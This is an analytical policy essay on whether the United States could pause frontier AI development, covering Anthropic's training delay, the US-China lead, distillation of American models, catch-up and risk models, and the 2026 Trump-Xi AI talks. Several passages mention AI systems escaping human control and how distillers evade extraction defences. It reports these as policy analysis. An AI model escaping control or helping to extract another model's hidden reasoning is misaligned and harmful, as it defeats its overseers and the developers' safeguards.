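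The most novel measure is a waiting period on self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic very little. If the company trained such a model every three months, the wait would apply about 15 per cent of the time, and researchers could keep using the previous model meanwhile. A 90-day wait would have a much larger effect, because on that schedule each model would be nearly obsolete before it could help to build another.

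The fear that shareholders would immediately abandon a company that delayed its next model proved wrong in this case. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially for shares that had been public for less than two weeks and had recently fallen below their initial price of $83. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend.

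Amodei presented the steps to slow down as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong.

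### Did anyone's pace fall?

Some projects clearly slowed. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements delay releases. Training runs stood idle at OpenAI in August and September, and Anthropic's next model will be at least six weeks late.

A slowdown in the field as a whole is much harder to find. Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models between Amodei's two essays, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Holding Mythos back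 from customers in the spring evidently hadn't stopped that acceleration.

METR made its estimate before Anthropic announced the training delay, so the estimate can't show whether the delay will work. The release schedule won't show that for a while either, because pretraining happens months before a model reaches customers. If Anthropic resumes in January and Google and OpenAI have kept going, Anthropic's lead will most likely be smaller and the frontier will be almost where it would have been without the delay. The delay would matter more if rivals copied it, or if Anthropic used the six weeks to find a safety method that rivals adopted.

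## How long could a leading nation stop before a rival overtook it?

In his call to pace the frontier, Dario Amodei wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead without China doing the same, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian). This treats the lead as if it were the same as the catch-up time. The lead is the number of months by which American models precede equally capable Chinese ones. The catch-up time is the number of months China would need to draw level if American companies stopped today. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* They would be equal if Chinese companies kept progressing at their present speed after an American halt. But some of that speed comes from copying American models, and after a halt there would be less and less left to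 copy.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone deciding whether to slow down should ask what the gap would become if the United States did so. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers can measure the lead, though, and then estimate how much of China's progress is its own.

### How large is the lead?

The usual starting point is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index of capability. On this index, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

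Estimates of the American lead rose and fell with each big release in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building what users see on a website). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says that it "reset the AI race overnight". But the American and British governments tested K3 together and found it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. By late November the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to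 nine months, after Washington restricted chip rentals and American companies made their models harder to copy.

Most of these estimates depend on when companies release their models, so they probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, which would make it about nine months, but this adjustment is one analyst's judgement.

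### Why the gap looks smaller in per cent

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. The 2.7 per cent appears to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower score.

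That percentage means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent even though no model had changed. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a narrow margin, but people often ask questions that both models can answer well.

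Other tests give very different percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In November the leading Chinese model scored 47 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below the leading American model's 65. (Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese models' results slightly.) How many months a gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. In 2026 Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models on its own index, which corresponded to about four months. If progress speeds up, the same 8 points will correspond to less time.

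### What China gains by following

A company can progress more cheaply by using what the leader has built, proved, published or leaked. This is fast following, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese companies can adopt efficiency tricks that American ones have tested, and they can buy training data and practice tasks a few months later for a fraction of the original price. They can read American research, steal it, or hire people who worked on it. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

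The most disputed channel is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques. A company that distils the finished model gets some of the benefit without doing that training itself. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

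Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and 80,000 Hours attributes over 151 million messages to Alibaba alone. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The article says distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

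The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation narrows the American lead, in a calculation summarised by ChinaTalk. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates from DeepSeek's experiments and similar evidence that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

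Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to a little over three months. Six and a half months therefore corresponds to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours says that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

The calculation leaves an expected lead of six and a half months, almost exactly what Epoch observes. This match is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves no room for other kinds of fast following, or Chinese inventions, to have shortened the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that fast following as a whole is worth more than six and a half months and that the real lead is about nine. If both estimates are right, China would be more than 15 months behind without American help, and the difference in compute would explain only 13 of those months.

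The evidence on distillation is also limited, because DeepSeek could see everything its own model produced, whereas a company distilling Claude sees only what Anthropic shows to customers. National totals can mislead too, because what matters is how much compute goes into one project. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimated that even Google had only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute. A country with less compute could still compete if it put a larger share of it into one project.

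Several experts think people exaggerate the role of distillation. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation but that it was far from the only factor in China's progress. Kyle Chan of Brookings says distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies have produced innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. ChinaTalk accepts this but replies that Chinese innovations also spread to American companies. It adds that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so China has no obvious advantage in finding new methods. On that view, even a brilliant Chinese industry would need compute or copying to keep its present pace.

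### The 2026 campaign against distillation

If copying matters this much, the United States could gain time by preventing it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models through disguised accounts. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint mechanism to counter distillation, and that both houses of Congress took up bills against it. In July Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

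The companies get little help from American law. LawAI, which studies law and AI, thinks a trade-secret claim against distillation is very unlikely to succeed. So the companies have mostly relied on technical defences. They hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot extraction attempts. Anthropic says its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and it may lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result. At OpenAI, testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent.

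A 90 per cent fall in harvested messages may reduce what China learns by less than 90 per cent. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect because a customer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and anyone can check whether the code works. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

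### How a follower slows down as it gets closer

The economist Li Gan has built these ideas into a model of catching up, in which a follower progresses in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month, and fast following, which Gan calls diffusion, closes a certain share of the remaining gap. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, and the follower depends more on its own research.

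Let *G* be the gap when the leader stops, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

1. At first the follower moves at a speed of *a* + *δG*.
2. The gap shrinks as it catches up, so there is less to copy. Its speed falls by a constant proportion each month, and after *t* months it is (*a* + *δG*) × e^(−*δt*).
3. When the follower draws level, it has nothing left to copy and its speed is just *a*. Setting the two speeds equal gives the catch-up time, *T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*, where ln is the natural logarithm.
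4. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the leader had also been moving at *a* + *δG*, so its lead in months was *G* / (*a* + *δG*).
5. Let *u* be *δG*/*a*, the amount the follower gained from copying relative to its own research. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

A follower that copies nothing has a *u* of almost zero, and its catch-up time equals the lead. The more a follower relies on copying, the longer it takes to catch up. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. In that case, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress before the halt came from copying and 20 per cent from its own research. The table shows this case month by month.

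| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Follower's speed compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

Gan took the six-month lead and China's 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a finding. Gan then worked backwards to the share of the follower's progress that copying must provide. That share is sensitive to the inputs. With the catch-up time fixed at 12 months, it is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, it is 81 per cent for a six-month lead.

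Twelve months may be too long. Gan's follower does research as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas the Institute for Progress estimate implies that China has about 6 per cent. When Gan made the follower's own research about twice as fast, which is close to what 6 per cent would give, the follower caught up in 9.1 months.

The institute's own figures suggest a similar range, from six and a half to 13 months. They imply that without distillation, Chinese companies would be 13 months behind but advancing at the normal pace, so they would reach the frozen frontier 13 months after an American halt. If distillation always closes half of the remaining gap, its benefit shrinks to nothing as they approach the frontier, and they still need 13 months. They need only six and a half months if distillation instead keeps them a fixed six and a half months ahead of where they would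 otherwise be, right up to the frontier.

A reasonable guess for late 2026 is therefore six to 13 months, or a little longer if the hidden part of the American lead is real. That supports the Future of Life Institute's claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. A year's pause would be much riskier. Limiting copying would help, but perhaps less than its supporters hope. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

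### How slowly could the leader go?

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for much longer. Once the follower catches up, it has only its own research to rely on, so it can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as that research allows. In the example above, the United States could slow to about a fifth of its old pace and never lose the lead.

A leader that slowed to half its old pace would have much less room for error. Its lead would shrink until it was worth about two months of progress at the old speed. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would need less than seven months to catch up, instead of 12. So Amodei's limit is too strict for a steady slowdown, but a nation that slows down reduces the lead it would need for a full stop later.

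In Gan's full model, a leader racing at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research. It could cut this to about 0.86 per cent and keep its lead. If it cut this to 0.5 per cent and put a quarter of its compute into safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, and partly because the follower is weak. If the follower had 6 per cent of the leader's compute, the threshold would rise to roughly 3 per cent, still a tiny fraction of what American companies spend on research today.

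Being overtaken might not be permanent either. Gan simulated a leader that waits for 36 months while its follower keeps going. The follower passes it but then has nobody to copy, and the leader restarts with three more years of accumulated compute and wins the race in month 40. This result again depends on a weak follower, and it would be little comfort if the rival used its temporary lead to do serious harm. But Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, also seems to think copying has limits. He banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to get ahead.

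### Would a pause make catastrophe less likely?

Staying ahead is only useful if the leader can use the time to make AI safer. Gan also simulated the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get through this period and faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on its own side. These numbers also come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. In the simulation, safety research lowers the danger, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

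The results depend heavily on when the danger ends. Gan's main assumption is that it ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes developing its AI, for example because that country uses its AI to protect everyone. The alternative is that each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if danger lasts until both finish |
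|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down throughout, with 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Limits the monthly risk from its own AI | 97% | 99% |
| Does research only with models that are several months old | 87% | 97% |

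Under the main assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the risk from 80 to 29 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the extra safety research. A leader that spent the same 12 months serving more customers would cut the risk only to 71 per cent and would lose its lead.

On the alternative assumption, the pause hardly helps, because the follower still builds equally powerful AI with worse precautions. The leader could reduce the risk by sharing what it learns. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk after a pause would fall from 94 to 47 per cent. Whether stopping alone looks sensible in this model therefore depends less on the length of the lead than on whether the leader's success can protect the world from the follower's mistakes, a question Gan answers by assumption.

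In the main simulation, two domestic safety rules make the leader's own AI safer but raise the global risk above the 80 per cent risk of an all-out race. The first caps monthly risk, and the second bans using the newest models for research. Both slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up when both systems are most dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a much milder version of the second rule. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, though, neither rule raises the global risk above that of a race.

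Gan describes these percentages as the results of an illustrative scenario, and they are not forecasts. Nearly every important input is an assumption: the lead, the catch-up time, the initial danger, the speed of AI progress, and how much safety research helps. When Gan doubled the length of the period to 36 months, the best pause left a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 per cent. The simulations are useful mainly for comparing policies under the same assumptions, and even the ranking changes with the rule for when danger ends.

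### What would shorten the time

A rival that stole the leader's best model could erase the whole lead in a day. Gan's formula would then put the gap at zero, although the rival would still need enough chips to run the model and would have to improve it on its own. A pause makes theft more dangerous, because thieves have longer to try and a stolen model stays as good as the leader's best. A nation that planned to stop would be wise to secure its models first.

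More chips would also shorten the time China needs to catch up. If the Institute for Progress is right, each doubling of China's compute relative to America's is worth about three months. In Gan's model, a follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even if it copied nothing. Washington has a lot of control over China's supply of compute. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, obtain others through smugglers, and rent most of the rest abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to a rented data centre in Malaysia with their training data on hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. China could also get more out of its chips by pooling them, as in an AI Futures Project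 scenario where it puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national project.

AI that does research may be the hardest of the three to allow for. The simple formula assumes that the follower's own research stays at the same speed. If Chinese models doubled that speed at the start of an American pause, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight, and if they quadrupled it, to about five. Most AI research is software work, and according to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. The speedup could begin with copying, and CNAS (2026) warns that as AI-driven research comes closer, each distilled generation of models locks in its gains. American companies could stop selling access to their models, but a Chinese model that had already learned from them how to do research would keep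 that ability. Even with the same lead in months, the United States would therefore have less time if it stopped after Chinese models had learned to do research than if it stopped before.

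## Would the rival keep going?

A rival can catch up only if it keeps working after the leader stops. Scott Bessent assumed that China would keep working, and Chinese officials could say the same of the United States. They would have better evidence, because the American president has repeatedly said so in public.

### Washington's refusal

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, reporters asked Donald Trump about the idea. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also thought that winning would help to address the risks, but didn't explain how.

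Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but thought that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for that reason and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that the country had to stay ahead of China.

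Trump held to his position when Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. On the morning of their talks he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him estimating the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

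Trump's estimate of the lead is well above the four to nine months that most analysts gave in 2026. If he were right, his case against slowing down would be weaker. Unless AI sped up its research, a rival 18 months behind would probably need at least 18 months to catch up, so the United States could stop for a year and still be ahead.

Some American politicians want to slow AI development. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called in September for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". His party did well in the November elections, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes it as poised to take control of both houses of Congress. But GZERO expects the Democrats to take a firmer line on chip sales to China. It predicts that Congress will add more export controls to a defence bill likely to come up for a vote in December.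 Those controls would slow China rather than the United States.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the slowdown debate by calling for open and inclusive development of AI and criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Qi's article, in the state-run Global Times, was more hostile. The Chinese experts it quotes argue that Amodei and the officials who rejected his plan both want to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

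The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. To a Chinese official, this could easily look like a plan in which American companies choose to slow down while Chinese companies are forced to.

Xi himself has been more conciliatory. At the White House he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that he told Trump the two countries might compete but could "cooperate even more", and should not guard against each other. Earlier in the year he had called for more laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about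 whether either government could contain the technology.

The bluntest Chinese warning came in November from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

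None of these statements includes an offer to slow down. Nearly every American AI company also says that humans should stay in control, while continuing to train larger models. Xi's appeal not to guard against each other is partly an objection to American export controls. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's diplomacy as an attempt to buy time and head off new controls. The Qiushi essay is harder to explain this way, since its main readers are Chinese officials. It is fairly good evidence that some people in the party take loss of control seriously, but not that they would give up an advantage to prevent it.

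### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first session during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

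At the September summit, the two governments then set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both confirmed the agreements, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

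The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), states that the leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. The term here means AI, so the dialogue's name doesn't imply that the two governments discussed limits on systems far beyond human ability.

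The November meeting in Shenzhen produced fewer outcomes that both sides confirmed. Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this and the Chinese account, in which Xi made only a general appeal for human control. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

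| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must always be involved | AI in general must stay under human control |
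| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders agreed that some are needed | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks |

The incident channel could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, since a quick explanation might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The military understanding is even vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not yet decided what counts as a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

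Bessent had hoped for something closer to safety regulation. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That exchange would be valuable, but better testing doesn't by itself slow development. Nothing that either government announced after the two summits limits how fast it may develop AI.

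### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was the ultimate goal and that AGI was only a starting point. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in some areas, and several Chinese companies have distilled American models on a huge scale. The Chinese government's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Zee News, an Indian broadcaster, reported that government-backed funds put an estimated $180 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

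China's current spending looks modest for a country trying to win a race to superintelligence. Zee News cites a forecast that China's top internet companies would spend a little over $70 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, 15 to 20 per cent of what the American giants were expected to spend. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times higher in the United States than in China, although this comparison leaves out much of China's state funding. The low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition.

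China's limited purchases of American chips are better evidence of its priorities. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Washington licenses for sale to China, yet Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chip industry. He thought they were probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within two or three years would presumably want every H200 it could get. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now to become independent of American suppliers.

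Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies had less need for the H200 while they could rent better chips abroad. The American restrictions on such rentals, announced on 16 November, should help settle this. If orders stay low once renting becomes difficult, it will be more likely that China cares most about self-sufficiency.

Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued for this view in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in mid-2025. He argued that China's leading AI developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, and that most of their work would go into products for consumers and businesses. Officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he doubted they had thought through its implications.

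Triolo's point about civilian companies is weaker than he suggests. OpenAI is a civilian company too, and the Chinese military reportedly buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's. His essay also predates Kimi K3 and most of the 2026 debate about loss of control, so Chinese officials may have thought much more about superintelligence since.

The evidence better supports his emphasis on applications. GZERO rates China ahead of the United States in integrating AI into industry and government and in generating electricity, but behind it in capital and compute. In July 2026, China also signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators quoted there expect American restrictions to push China further towards self-sufficiency.

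Other analysts think the rivalry at the frontier is real and getting worse. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in *The chip war's next battleground* that both governments are looking for weaknesses in each other's supply chains, and that the Shenzhen summit ended without extending their trade truce. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the May summit by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would manage tensions rather than resolve them.

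The two views are compatible if one distinguishes the companies from the state. Alibaba can aim for superintelligence while the government cares more about robots, hospitals and domestic chips. The government's economic planning agency also promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. For an American deciding whether to stop, the most worrying possibility is that the state adopts the companies' goal and concentrates its scarce compute in one or two of them.

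### How belief in a race can create one

Triolo calls the race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk and governance, and several co-authors have traced how American companies promoted the idea of a race. Their work is the basis of Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Just after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

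The argument is that Americans misread China's priorities, and that their response then changed those priorities. Washington restricted chip exports in 2022 because it feared what China might do with advanced AI. China then invested more in its own chips, which Americans could take as further evidence of a race. Triolo thinks a government that came to believe its rival was about to reach AGI might direct compute to one or two national champions, attack the rival's data centres or, in China's case, move against Taiwan.

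A small change to the earlier payoff table shows how beliefs could do this. Suppose each government values stopping together at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and stopping alone at 0. Racing alone is worth less than stopping together because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Let *p* be the probability that the other side stops.

1. A government that stops can expect 3*p*.
2. A government that races can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.
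3. Stopping is therefore better if *p* is more than one half.

Both governments would stop if each thought the other was 60 per cent likely to stop. But if speeches and newspaper advertisements lowered both estimates to 40 per cent, both would race, and each would conclude that it had been right to doubt the other.

In the original table, racing was the better choice whatever the other side did, so a false belief about China could not have caused a race. The argument therefore works only if both governments fear AI enough to prefer a joint halt to victory. Trump evidently doesn't. But talk of a race may instead have persuaded him that the winner will dominate everyone else. Better information about Chinese intentions wouldn't correct that belief, because it is about what the winner gains.

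People who think the rivalry is real can reasonably reply that China published its plan to lead the world in AI five years before the American chip controls, and that the two countries would still be divided over Taiwan and trade if nobody had ever mentioned an AI race. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to want better models. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates of the race have legitimate concerns. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, goes further and treats the Chinese threat as a performance to justify unpopular data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence of distillation and military purchases.

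Race talk has probably worsened a rivalry that already existed. Triolo's claim that export controls accelerated Chinese AI looks weaker than it did in 2025. The controls may have helped China's effort to make its own chips, but Chinese models seemed to be falling further behind in late 2026, as the controls tightened.

Even a real rivalry doesn't by itself make racing sensible. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares AI to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably run, but two people on the starting line would do better to cancel the race. For example, if dominating the rival is worth 1, being dominated is worth −2 and cancelling the race is worth 0, then racing is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds.

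This may help explain the leaders' different tones in September. Trump, who thought he was far ahead, saw no reason to share anything, while Xi, who was behind, asked for cooperation. But Goldstein and Salib's runners have to cancel the race together, because if only one sits down, the other can still win.

### What China would probably do if America stopped

China would most likely keep going at first. Its companies would have a chance to win customers, and its officials have described American talk of slowing down as a way to contain China. Those officials might not believe a halt was genuine, since they couldn't see inside American laboratories. *Algorithmic brinkmanship*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, says Chinese cybersecurity authorities believe that American AI is already part of offensive operations against China's critical infrastructure. An American halt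 would not necessarily end those operations, because they could continue with existing models.

What China would do after it caught up is much less clear. If its government mainly wants useful applications and independence from foreign suppliers, it would have less reason to pay for the expensive research needed to go further, and its fear of losing control might influence its decisions more. If it wants superintelligence, an American halt would be its best opportunity. The evidence on chip purchases slightly favours the first possibility, but the government's priorities could change quickly once it was in the lead.

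Bessent's statement that the Chinese won't pause goes beyond this evidence, because it also rules out a joint pause. Xi hasn't publicly offered one, but Trump announced before their September talks that he wanted no new limits, so the summit did little to test whether China would accept them.

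## When would stopping alone be in a nation's interest?

Stopping alone looks like a loss for the United States if China would most likely keep going. But the argument for racing assumes that winning is the best outcome, and a country that won but lost control of its own AI would gain nothing. Taking that risk into account makes a strong case for stopping together, but a much narrower one for stopping alone.

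### The race as a stag hunt

After lowering the value of racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of a joint stop from 3 to 5, because they think cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI, keep either state from dominating the other, and perhaps make war less likely. Their final payoffs are as follows.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
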